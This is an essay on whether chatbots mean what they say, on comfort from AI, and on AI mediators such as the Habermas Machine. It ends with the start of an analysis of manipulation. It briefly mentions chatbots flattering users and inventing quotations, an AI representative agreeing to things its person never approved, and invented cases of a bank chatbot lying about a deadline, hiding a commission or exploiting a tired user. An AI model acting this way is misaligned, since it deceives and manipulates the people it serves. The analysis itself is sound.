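Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, hold that the reply to Daniel has no literal meaning, because a speaker's intentions fix what words mean on a given occasion and models lack the right intentions. In their example, Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window. She believes it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would call her statement false, and they conclude that "bat" means what Sita intended even though her listeners took it the other way.

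Daniel's sentence is similarly ambiguous. If his mother said "I am sorry about your father" after the man had insulted the guests at a wedding, she would be apologising. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that only an intention can determine which meaning the sentence has. They apply this to every word, because any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages, and an intention has to settle which one is in use.

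This conclusion weakens one of the main complaints about machine sympathy. A meaningless sentence cannot be false, so nobody could accuse the chatbot of falsely telling Daniel that it felt sorrow. Stone and Stojnić similarly argue that anyone who accuses a chatbot of flattery, or of inventing quotations as ChatGPT did with Guinzburg, assumes that its sentences mean what they appear to mean.

They answer with a case in which a speaker's words mean something other than what he intends. A doctor points at Room 9 and says that "she" should get her medication in two hours. He doesn't know that the patients have swapped rooms or that his watch has stopped, so the nurse treats the wrong woman at the wrong time. The nurse can fairly say that she followed his instructions, because she acted on the public meaning of his words.

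Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the doctor still meant to speak English and to give an instruction. The case shows that meaning can differ from intention, but not that there can be meaning without any intention. Still, Stone and Stojnić have the stronger argument about the reply to Daniel. He had just written that his father was dead, so any English reader would take the reply as a condolence, and that shared understanding seems enough to make it one. They do not claim that the *chatbot* meant anything by it. One can therefore accept that its words have meaning and still deny, with Grice, that a speaker meant them.

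### A partial speaker, or the company's

Williams and Bayne cite Reto Gubelmann (2024) as one of the philosophers who deny that models assert anything. Gubelmann objects that models have neither intentions nor interests of their own. Drawing on Kant, he argues that a living thing has goals because it works to keep itself going, while an engineered mechanism has no goals of its own, and that something without goals cannot act, let alone speak.

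Williams and Bayne prefer a position in between. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day may only half understand what she is doing, but it would be odd to say that her answer is nothing like an assertion. They call this proto-assertion and think the term fits chatbots too, though for different reasons. Chatbots have states somewhat like beliefs, and they often defend what they have written, give reasons for it and withdraw it when corrected. Other philosophers reply that speech acts do not come in degrees, and it is hard to say what half a promise would oblige anyone to do.

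The dispute matters in practice because it bears on responsibility. An influential view associated with the American philosopher Robert Brandom holds that to assert something is to become answerable for it, so that others may demand reasons and blame the speaker if it proves false. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, whose argument Williams and Bayne discuss, conclude that something can make assertions only if others can sanction it and losing credibility is bad for it. They imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to criticism but has nothing at stake, and they think the same is true of current chatbots.

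If a chatbot cannot be responsible for what it says, perhaps the company that runs it can. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that AI systems can make no truthful claims and that people must direct their demands at the firms that run them. Philip Nickel gave a philosophical version of this idea in 2013, using the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The girl speaks in the shop, but the father is responsible for the request. This proxy view works well for a bank's automated letter of condolence. Nobody thinks the bank grieves, but by sending the letter it has acknowledged the death and owes the family some consideration.

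The proxy view works less well for Daniel's chatbot. The father knew he wanted flour, but nobody at the company wanted to tell Daniel anything. Williams and Bayne also raise a dilemma for the view. If the chatbot only passes on the company's words, the view leaves out how much the model contributes. If the chatbot interprets the company's wishes and speaks for it with some freedom, as an agent or a lawyer would, it needs the understanding that is in doubt.

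Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, finds a further difficulty. Speakers owe it to a particular person that what they assert is true, or that they keep their promise. Suppose the chatbot also tells Daniel that it will be there whenever he needs it, and the company closes the service in the spring. Daniel has lost something he was promised, but no employee promised it or could have foreseen those words. Löhr concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or people must broaden the idea of responsibility to include them, and he prefers to broaden it.

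It is hard to see what Daniel would gain from that, because a program cannot compensate him or be ashamed. Making companies answer for words that nobody chose seems a better solution, and at least one tribunal has done so. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay. Löhr accepts that a new law can fill a responsibility gap, though he would add that this means the gap existed. Such a ruling deals with false information and perhaps with broken promises, but it cannot supply the sorrow that a program's condolence lacks.

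### Real but one-sided communication

Fenoglio combines Luhmann's listener with Brandom's idea of responsibility. He holds that people do communicate with language models, but that only the human side has obligations. The human receiver alone decides whether an output is correct, only humans are accountable for it, and it has practical standing only if people act on it. This explains why Daniel can have a real exchange with a model that has no obligations to him. Fenoglio thinks more capable models would not change this, because being accountable is a position in a social practice, and doing well on a test doesn't put anyone in that position.

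His first condition looks too strong. Raters, engineers and automatic checks correct a model long before Daniel sees its reply, so the receiver isn't the only judge. The condition also leaves Daniel to check the reply when he is poorly placed to do it. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) proposes moving part of that burden back to the system. A machine should state something flatly only if it can show grounds that people can inspect and challenge, and should otherwise label the matter "Undetermined". The rule suits a claim about bereavement fares, but it would also forbid "I am sorry", since a model has no grounds to show for that.

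However, people decide who may hold such a position, much as a court decides who may give evidence. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position. If they did, the asymmetry would reflect present arrangements and be less permanent than he suggests.

### What depends on a mind

Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that disputes of this kind conflate separate dimensions of meaning and agency. Once these are separated, a good deal does not depend on whether models have mental states. If Stone and Stojnić are right, the sentences have their ordinary meanings either way. Daniel can understand a reply and act on it, and a court can make the company pay if the reply misleads him. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers an airport announcement that could come from an employee or a computer. If the source is reliable, a passenger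 who hears that the flight leaves from gate 12 learns the same thing in both cases, so the speaker's beliefs may not be needed to pass the knowledge on.

Sympathy is different, because the message is about the speaker's state of mind. As with the chatbot that told Marta it would be sad, "I am sorry about your father" is a false report if the model has no such feeling. Mental states also determine whether a model can lie or only produce falsehoods, and whether it could mean anything in Grice's sense. They would not settle who is responsible, since a chatbot with feelings would still have no money and no standing in court.

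Engineers might one day build a model that has the states its sentences describe. Stone and Stojnić doubt that this would be an improvement, and ask developers to think harder about the effects of what chatbots say. A simpler remedy in Daniel's case is to change the sentence to "Losing a father is very hard," which is true whoever or whatever writes it.

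## Comfort from a machine

Suppose Daniel reads the chatbot's reply about his father and feels better. Perhaps nobody was sorry for him, but his relief is real, and psychologists can measure it. In a typical experiment, they ask people to describe something painful, send them a reply, and vary either who wrote the reply or who they say wrote it.

### The 2024 experiment

In Yin, Jia and Wakslak's *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), participants recorded an account of a complicated situation in their lives, such as losing a job or caring for a difficult parent. Either another participant or Bing Chat, an early Microsoft chatbot, then wrote a reply. The researchers told each recipient that the reply came from a person or from Bing Chat, whether or not that was true.

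*실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, the web page of a Korean statistics course, reanalyses the data from the 456 people who rated their replies. On a seven-point scale of how heard the reply made them feel, Bing Chat's replies averaged 5.74 and the human ones 5.17. The label mattered slightly more. Replies that people believed were human averaged 5.81, and those they believed were from AI averaged 5.13. This second gap is a Cohen's *d* of 0.49, meaning that the difference between the averages was 0.49 times the typical spread of individual scores. A random person who believed the reply was human would give a higher score than a random person who believed it was from AI about 64% of the time.

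Wakslak said in USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard* that the two effects "essentially cancel each other out". People who knew their reply came from a machine felt about as heard as people who knew theirs came from a human.

The machine's advantage has a fairly ordinary explanation. Independent raters found that Bing Chat offered more emotional support and held back practical suggestions, while people tend to respond to a problem by trying to solve it. The human writers were also untrained strangers. Daniel's neighbour might write a clumsier message than Bing Chat or the strangers and still do him more good, because she knew his father.

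### The same words under another name

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, had a language model write every reply and changed only whether it was labelled as human or AI. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. They also reported more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. The result held across different reply lengths, delays and models.

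In the first of these studies, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds while an AI or another participant supposedly wrote to them. The label effect was *d* = 0.34, smaller than in the 2024 experiment. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the procedure with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and found *d* = 0.47. The replication was a Stanford University class project that was not peer reviewed, and Zhao kept only 272 of 348 recruits after checking their attention and answers. The larger figure is therefore weak evidence that the penalty is growing, but the penalty does not seem to depend on one company's model.

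Medical advice shows the same pattern. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, a 2024 experiment, 1,050 people read advice labeled as coming from a human, an AI or both. They rated the "human" advice as more empathic than the "AI" advice (*d* = 0.27), and the jointly labeled advice as no more empathic than the "AI" advice. According to PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy until people learn a machine*, when researchers swapped the labels on therapy transcripts, real therapists' words also scored much lower once readers thought a machine had produced them.

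### When people can choose

Outside the laboratory, people usually know what they are talking to and can go elsewhere. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which participants chose between correctly labelled replies from a human and from OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in a scene. In one scene, someone arrives to tell their father how much they love him and finds that he has died in his sleep. In the fourth study, participants described six experiences of their own and later received real replies to one or two of them.

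| Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Share of choices for a human | Lead of AI replies in ratings (points on a seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 adults online | Five research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 196 students | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 195 students | Highly rated writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 148 adults online, own experiences | Other online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 |

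The last column shows ratings of overall quality for the first study and of empathy for the others. Wenger and colleagues call it a paradox that people chose the source whose replies they rated lower.

The paradox is weaker than it sounds. People chose a human 58% of the time, which is only a mild preference because indifferent people would do so half the time. About a quarter of the participants in the first and last studies mostly chose AI. The AI replies' lead also depended on who wrote the human replies. The five research assistants each had to write 40 sympathetic messages to imaginary people, and their later messages were probably not their best. The lead almost disappeared against better writers, although the scenes had changed too. None of the studies compared AI replies with replies from a friend.

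People can also want something from a reply beyond its wording. Rubin's team offered participants an immediate answer from AI or a later one from a person. Nautilus' *Your Chatbot "Friend" Is Only Pretending to Like You* (2025) reported that 40% were willing to wait up to two years for the person. They were presumably expressing a feeling more than a plan, and the other 60% preferred not to wait. More tellingly, Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that some participants chose to wait just so that a person would read what they had written, without replying.

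### Care or prejudice?

One explanation for the label effect is that people value human attention because it takes time and someone chose to give it. Daniel's neighbour spent ten minutes on him when she had other things to do that evening. Her message therefore gives him some evidence that he matters to her, and that she may help if things get worse. A chatbot's message gives him less evidence of this, because it would have answered anyone, at the same length, as often as they liked. Perry (2026), in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, argues that people value empathy partly as a prediction of how someone will treat them later, and that it loses credibility when they think AI wrote or edited it.

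The other explanation is prejudice. People may dislike machines and rate whatever comes from one lower as a result.

Prejudice doesn't explain everything, because the label doesn't damage every kind of reply. Rubin's team had the model write replies that stressed either understanding the person's feelings, sharing them, or caring about the person. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that the label made almost no difference to the replies about understanding, while replies about sharing and caring seemed more empathic when attributed to a human. Zhao found a similar pattern. In the 2024 data, the AI label lowered ratings of a reply's accuracy by only about a third of a point, but lowered ratings of how connected people felt to the writer by nearly a full point. People apparently accept that a machine can understand what they said but doubt that it cares.

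Prejudice against machine writing is an even weaker explanation for the people who waited just to be read, since they were not going to receive any writing. Perry has also tested more directly whether effort matters, in experiments that varied how much the storyteller and the responder put in. Perceived human effort strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support people felt.

Some results suggest instead that people distrust machines in general. In the medical experiment, the AI label lowered ratings of reliability about as much as ratings of empathy (*d* = 0.28), although medical advice can be reliable whether or not the adviser cares about the patient. But the label did not change ratings of how comprehensible the advice was. USC Marshall reports that people who feel more positively towards AI penalised it less. They may be less prejudiced, or a listener's feelings may matter less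 to them.

Participants in Wenger and colleagues' studies thought the AI replies had taken more effort than the human ones, which is the most awkward finding for the idea that comfort means more when it takes effort to give. A program that writes a paragraph in two seconds has made no effort in the ordinary sense. Participants may have judged the care visible in the text, or answered as if the machine were a person. Still, in two of the four studies, perceived effort was a significantly stronger predictor of how heard people felt when the writer was human.

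A machine's lack of feeling can also be welcome. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies with 3,341 employed American adults about minor upsets such as a rude remark. People feared judgment less when support came from AI than when it came from a person, and this improved their well-being. They also expected little empathy from AI, so it was more likely to exceed their expectations. Someone who can care about Daniel can also think less of him, and may mention to a colleague that he cried. If people think a chatbot can neither care about them nor judge them, it makes sense that they feel safer talking to it.

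Prejudice probably explains part of the penalty, especially for advice. The care explanation fits more of the evidence, because the penalty is largest when a reply makes claims about its writer's own feelings. If so, the participants made a reasonable inference from the label, which agrees with the doubts about sincerity in machine condolences.

Raveendhran and Foulk warn that people's expectations of AI may change with experience. If they do, the advantage chatbots get from low expectations could shrink, since regular users won't keep being surprised by a chatbot's kindness.

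### Loneliness over weeks and months

A single reply poorly represents how people such as Marta use these systems. She wrote for 40 minutes, and might have done so every night until spring.

Short conversations with AI seem to help. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier experiment in which people disclosed their feelings for 25 minutes and gained much the same benefits whether they believed their partner was human or AI. Some of the relief must therefore come from putting feelings into words, which people can also do in a diary. Raveendhran and Foulk cite work by De Freitas and colleagues (2025), who found that companion apps relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and that users underestimated how much the apps would help.

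Surveys of users are less encouraging. Zhao, who has also studied companion apps, describes earlier research on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Interacting with its companions was associated with lower well-being. Users said the companions supported them and made them less lonely, but the companions could also displace relationships with people.

These findings are compatible. A drink relieves anxiety for an evening, yet heavy drinkers are often anxious. But the survey cannot show that the app lowered anyone's well-being, because unhappy people may be more likely to use it. Similarly, people who see a therapist are sadder on average than people who don't, probably because sadness leads people to seek therapy. Selection can also make an app look more helpful than it is, because a survey of current users misses everyone who found it useless and deleted it.

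Random assignment removes this problem only for the factors researchers assign. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a trial by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, and measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The people who used the chatbot most each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to see less of other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so the trial cannot show whether heavy use made people lonely, lonely people used it heavily, or both.

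Four weeks is also a short time in a friendship. If Marta stops ringing her friends in March, they may keep ringing her until the summer, and the loss would appear only after they gave up. A better test would give a chatbot to some people and not to others, then compare how often the two groups saw their friends a year later. Even that would give only an average, which could hide both a housebound man who gained his only regular conversation and a student who stopped going out.

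### Whether comfort needs someone who cares

Defenders of machine comfort judge it by its effect on the person who receives it. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, acknowledges serious pitfalls but argues that AI's expressions of empathy could improve human welfare. The paper points out that people empathize more readily with those who resemble them, and that their empathy runs out. A nurse at the end of a double shift may have little left for the patient who complains most. A chatbot does not tire, and Marta's alternative at two in the morning was to be alone in her kitchen.

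Perry holds that something is missing even when a chatbot's words make someone feel better. When a chatbot tells someone that it feels their pain, she told Nautilus, "it's just faking it". On a strong version of this view, comfort is partly a relation between two people. Being comforted means having someone care how you are, and the warm feeling is a response to that care. A person comforted by a chatbot still has the feeling, but there is no care for it to respond to.

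People care about more than how comfort feels. Suppose a widow receives weekly letters from an old friend abroad, and after ten years learns that the friend had paid a stranger to write them. Every letter consoled her, but she would surely think she had lost something, because she wanted her friend's concern and got only the feeling of it.

But the friend deceived her, whereas Daniel knows he is talking to a program. The case shows that care is worth having and that faking it is wrong, but not that comfort without care is worthless. Many people turn to music for comfort after a funeral and don't mind that the recording doesn't care about them.

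*Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* suggests a more revealing comparison, with placebos. A sugar pill that eases a headache does some good, but one that eases the pain of appendicitis may keep a patient from going to hospital. The psychologist John Cacioppo thought of loneliness as a signal like hunger, which drives people to look for company. If he was right, a chatbot that soothes Marta through one bad night is like the headache pill, while one that soothes her so well that she stops looking for company is like the pill that masks appendicitis. Defenders of machine comfort have to take this risk seriously by their own standard, because comfort doesn't help someone for long if it leaves them more alone.

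The evidence shows that people can be comforted by a machine they know to be a machine. A short written reply from a machine often comforts people as well as one from a stranger, or better. But identical sentences comfort people less when they think the writer felt nothing, which suggests that a listener's feelings matter to the person being heard. Longer trials could show how regular use affects friendships, which is still unknown.

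No trial could settle whether someone who talks only to a chatbot for 30 years, and is content, has missed much. If comfort matters only for how it feels and what it leads to, that person may have missed very little. Perry's side would say that nobody cared about them in all that time, and no rating scale can measure how much that matters. Most people do not have to choose between a chatbot and other people. Daniel can take some comfort from the chatbot tonight and still be glad when his neighbour brings the soup on Thursday.

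## Machines that carry messages between people

AI probably has its best chance of serving human communication as a go-between, because people remain the speakers. If Daniel's neighbour had written her condolence note with a chatbot's help, it would still have come from someone who knew his father and was sorry, so it would have mattered much less whether a program can mean what it says. The most ambitious go-between so far deals with political questions, where people need some agreement with others who think quite differently.

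### How the Habermas Machine works

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help small groups find common ground on divisive questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a procedure that takes about 15 minutes per question:

1. Each participant privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and usually some reasons.
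2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32, that try to combine the opinions.
3. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, reads each person's paragraph and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the drafts that do best.
5. Participants rank these drafts themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
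6. Each participant privately criticises the winner. The first model writes revised statements in response, and the selection starts again.

Suppose three residents are discussing whether to close their high street to cars. Priya wants it closed. Tom has a shop there and wants it open. Ewa would love a quieter street, but on weekdays she drives her disabled father to the surgery. The second model might predict these rankings:

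| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Close it for good | Close it at weekends | Leave it open |
| Tom | Leave it open | Close it at weekends | Close it for good |
| Ewa | Close it at weekends | Leave it open | Close it for good |

Counting first choices gives a three-way tie, but the Habermas Machine compares the statements in pairs. Tom and Ewa prefer weekend closure to permanent closure, and Priya and Ewa prefer it to an open street, so weekend closure wins both comparisons by two to one. Sometimes no statement beats all the others, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, then compares chains of wins and ranks each chain by its narrowest win. Two almost identical proposals for weekend closure would split the first-choice votes, but each would still beat the other options in paired comparisons.

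Everything up to this point relies on predictions. If the second model overlooked Ewa's sentence about her father, it might predict that she would rank permanent closure first and weekend closure second. Permanent closure would then win both its comparisons. Ewa's own vote in step 5 could correct the mistake only if the drafts she saw still included a weekend proposal. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that such errors may fall mainly on people who struggle to put their views into words or who naturally write non-standard English. They suggest showing people the predictions so that they can correct them.

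### What the 2024 experiments found

The DeepMind team tested the machine on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five. To compare it with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six. One member of each group acted as mediator, an amateur who received some training and a bonus for every statement the group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest advantage. Outside readers found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but not significantly fairer as summaries of what people had written.

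The team also measured agreement within groups by subtracting the percentage of members in the minority on a question from the percentage in the majority. A group that splits four to one scores 60 points, and one that splits three to two scores 20. The average score rose by about eight points over a session. One person joining the majority in a group of five raises its score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to about one person doing so in every five discussions.

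Reading other people's views doesn't seem to explain the change. Another 372 people rated one another's written opinions without any mediation, and their agreement stayed the same. These participants never talked to each other, so the experiment didn't compare the machine with a conversation, though Tessler and colleagues describe it as a direct exchange of views. In an exploratory analysis, groups also converged similarly when a human mediator's statement was chosen over the machine's, so a good compromise text may bring people closer to agreement whoever writes it.

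The team's analysis of the wording suggests that the machine weighted minority opinions at least in proportion to their numbers, although training it to win approval might have led it to favour the majority. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Opinions still shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

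In spring 2023, 200 people chosen to reflect the British population used the machine in a virtual citizens' assembly. They discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier asylum rules rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no experts, and the machine does not check facts. If a group starts with a shared mistake, the statement it ends up with may be well written but repeat that mistake.

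### Agreement between people who never spoke

Tom might endorse a statement that some residents need to reach the surgery by car, but he may still not understand any of them. He wouldn't learn that this was Ewa's point, and he couldn't ask her how often she makes the trip or tell her what he would lose on a Saturday without passing trade.

The main objection to the machine is that participants deal with it instead of with each other. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández notes that participants act only four times, twice to write and twice to evaluate, and always alone. They never have to defend an opinion to someone who rejects it. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra imagines citizens in separate pods, each dealing only with the machine, and says this would not be deliberation. He adds that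 the 2024 experiments did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust each other.

Tessler and colleagues, who designed the procedure, concede that it largely lacks the trust, empathy and reciprocity that people can build face to face. They also see an advantage in privacy, because people may say what they really think when nobody can judge them. Ewa, for example, might not want to discuss her father's health in a hall full of neighbours. Participants often reported learning about other viewpoints, and almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt one.

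Critics also object to naming the machine after Habermas. *Jürgen Habermas saw deliberation as democracy’s lifeblood* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes his view that political legitimacy depends on open public argument. The DeepMind team cited him for the idea that rational people will agree under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández replies that Habermas did not make agreement the goal of discussion. People who argue seriously have to be open to agreeing, but they may fail, and in a late article Habermas called consensus "unattainable". Volpe raises a similar objection, which *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises as a possible conflict between optimising for consensus and people's autonomy in communicating.

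The machine's final statement can record both agreement and disagreement within a group, and Tessler and colleagues want people to treat it as a proposal that they can still reject. Palomo Hernández therefore goes too far when he says that the machine treats the statement as closed to debate. But the developers did train the machine to win approval. They admit that with very large groups this might produce short, bland statements with little content, since a vague sentence gives fewer people a reason to object.

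Someone also has to choose the questions. In the experiments, a language model generated them from the designers' examples, and the designers then removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández accepts that a town council could easily choose its own questions instead. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) worry more broadly that treating democracy as a technical problem takes the politics out of it.

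How much the missing conversation matters depends on what the group needs. A committee that only wants acceptable wording for a leaflet loses very little. But Tom and Ewa will meet on the same street for years. If the weekend closure goes badly, they will need some goodwill towards each other, and approving the same paragraph may not give them that.

### AI that helps people talk

Other systems help run the discussion but leave the talking to people. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes deliberative polls in six middle-income countries, in which researchers survey people before and after they discuss an issue. Groups of eight to ten met by video on a Stanford University platform that managed the queue of speakers, nudged people who had not volunteered to talk, and stepped in when someone was rude. Human experts answered the groups' questions. Washington,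 D.C. has tried another Stanford platform, DELiberationIO, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC*.

Experiments suggest that AI facilitators can help group members share what they know. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), group members started with different pieces of information. Groups with an AI facilitator shared 2.9 more facts on average than groups without a facilitator, while human facilitators made no significant difference. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar test in which 276 people, in groups of three, had to choose the best of three candidates. Facilitation aimed at the whole group brought out the most information about the best candidate. In half of the groups that received it, at least two members could see all of that candidate's strengths by the end.

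The evidence for AI is weaker on reaching agreement than on sharing facts. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups discussed how to allocate money to charities. Those with no facilitation strategy raised their average consensus score by 28.9 points, and those with one of the AI strategies raised theirs by 26.4. People who talk to each other may therefore converge well without a machine. Dividing a charity budget is probably easier than settling asylum policy, but the result makes the lack of a real conversation in the 2024 comparison look more serious.

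*Habermolt* (2026) notes that even with a very fast mediator, participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion changes. Its solution is to give each person an AI representative that deliberates on their behalf.

In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each member with an AI agent that began from that person's answer. In the closest comparisons, the agents reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had. About a fifth of the people never posted anything, whereas the agents almost always did. Tom's representative could likewise accept the weekend closure when Tom would have held out, and the village would then have an agreement without his consent. The agents in the study knew little about the people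 they replaced, so a better-informed representative might do better.

### Condolences, apologies and smart replies

People who receive a personal message often care who chose the words. In February 2023, after a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University, an office at Vanderbilt University emailed its own students about caring for one another. The email ended with a note that the text was a paraphrase from ChatGPT. The advice was ordinary and harmless, but students were offended, and the office apologised.

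In 2023, Bingjie Liu, Jin Kang and Lewen Wei asked 208 adults to imagine writing to an old friend called Taylor, for instance because they were exhausted by work. Everyone received a similar reply. People who learned that Taylor had used AI to improve it were less satisfied with it and less sure of the friendship. Those who learned that another person had helped Taylor reacted about as badly. This supports the idea, also raised by the experiments on empathy labels, that people look for signs of effort, and it is evidence against the explanation that they simply dislike machines. But Taylor was imaginary, and people can judge a real friend by years of other behaviour.

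Whether people think a message is sincere also depends on how much AI helped write it. In 2025 Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman surveyed 1,100 professionals about congratulatory messages at work. When a manager had used only a little AI help, 83% thought the message sincere, compared with 40% to 52% when she had used a lot. Most people apparently don't mind a manager using AI to correct her grammar, but many doubt that she is pleased for them if it wrote the whole message.

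Suspecting someone of using AI to write a message can do harm by itself. In a 2023 study of smart replies, the short answers that email and messaging apps suggest, Jess Hohenstein and colleagues found that people who used them wrote faster and more positively, and that their partners rated them as more cooperative. But people whose partners suspected them of using smart replies came across as less cooperative. Such suspicion is also unreliable. In experiments by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues from the same year, people did little better than chance when they guessed whether AI had written a dating profile or a job-seeker's self-description. Later models are unlikely to have made the guessing easier. Daniel's neighbour could spend an hour writing her note herself and still be suspected of using AI.

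Biased AI suggestions can also shift the sender's own opinions, as they did in the earlier experiment on social media. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later found the same kind of shift on other public issues in two experiments with 2,582 people. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not remove the effect. Private feelings may not shift as easily as opinions on public policy, but if Marta asks for a firm message to her brother and the draft calls him selfish, she may come to think of him that way. *AI-mediated environments and the reconfiguration of symbolic convergence* makes the general point that AI which produces or modifies messages also influences what seems relevant in a conversation. The draft could therefore determine what Marta's message is about, even if she agrees with every sentence in it.

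### Giving someone a voice

Some people cannot communicate their message without a machine. When a hospital has no interpreter at night, a patient who speaks only Tigrinya can use a translation app to describe her pain to an English-speaking doctor. The description is still hers, even though the app chooses every English word.

Machine translation is dangerous because a speaker who doesn't know the other language can't check it. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker who had posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, because the site's software had translated it as "attack them". Human interpreters make mistakes too, but they can notice that a sentence sounds odd and ask what the speaker meant. A translation app can give speakers some chance to catch an error by showing them its output translated back into their own language.

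Devices that turn brain signals into speech can also misstate what someone means, even when he knows exactly what he wants to say. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, implanted electrodes in the brain of a man whose motor neurone disease had made his speech almost impossible to understand. In 2024 they reported that software, helped by a language model that chose likely words, could turn his attempts to speak into text with about 97% accuracy. A computer read the text aloud in a voice modelled on his old one. In 2025 the team reported a device that turned his attempts directly into sound. He could stress a word or raise his pitch to ask a question, but listeners understood only about 60% of the words. Word prediction made the earlier system clearer, but it risked replacing an unusual word he meant with a more common one.

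### Aid and substitution

A machine aids a person's communication, rather than substituting for it, when the person decides what to say, can reject a version that gets it wrong, and is there to answer for it afterwards. This does not depend on how much of the text the machine produces, since a translation app writes everything the doctor reads and is still an aid. If Daniel asks his neighbour what she meant by a line in her note, she should be able to tell him, even if a chatbot suggested the line. An AI representative fails this test when it makes a concession that the person it represents has never considered. The Habermas Machine passes in part, because Tom can reject the group statement but Ewa has no way to ask him about it.

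Apologies and condolences also require the sender's attention, which gives them much of their value. A man who has hurt his sister can ask a chatbot for an apology, agree with it and send it without working out what he did, even though she may have wanted him to understand that. The chatbot could help by asking him what happened and what he regrets, then leaving him to write the message.

Tessler and colleagues propose a similar role for AI in politics, as a coach that asks people questions before a discussion and helps them put their own views into words. This could be especially useful to people like Ewa, whose most important point is easy to miss. Tessler and colleagues also warn that such coaching builds rapport, which makes manipulation easier.

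## What manipulation is and why it wrongs the listener

An AI coach that wins Ewa's trust could use it to help her say what she means, or to lead her towards what someone else wants. Telling these apart requires a definition of manipulation. Philosophers paid little attention to everyday manipulation until the late 1970s, but they have since proposed many definitions, mostly testing them on short invented cases. Five versions of one case are enough to distinguish the main definitions.

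Ana's car has broken down for good, and she needs another to get to work. She asks her bank's chatbot about borrowing £8,000. The bank has set up the chatbot to sell her a finance company's loan, at £200 a month for four years.

- (a) The chatbot gives her the accurate costs: £9,600 in all, of which £1,600 is interest, plus a charge for any late payment.
- (b) It gives the same costs but adds that the offer ends at midnight, although there is no deadline.
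- (c) It gives the same costs and says it will be disappointed if she declines.
- (d) It gives the same costs and recommends the loan, but hides the commission it earns for the bank on each sale.
- (e) It gives the same costs, but holds the offer back until late at night, when her messages show that she is tired and anxious about her job.

Assume that people at the bank deliberately chose each tactic, since philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation needs an intention.

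### Hidden influence

People can be manipulated while they are thinking about what to do. Ana thinks about the loan in all five versions, and the victims of guilt trips and sales tricks usually think too. The common claim that manipulation bypasses reason would therefore exclude almost all manipulation if it were used as a strict definition. It would best fit hypnosis and subliminal advertising, if they worked as well as people imagine, because they would change what someone does without giving her anything to think about.

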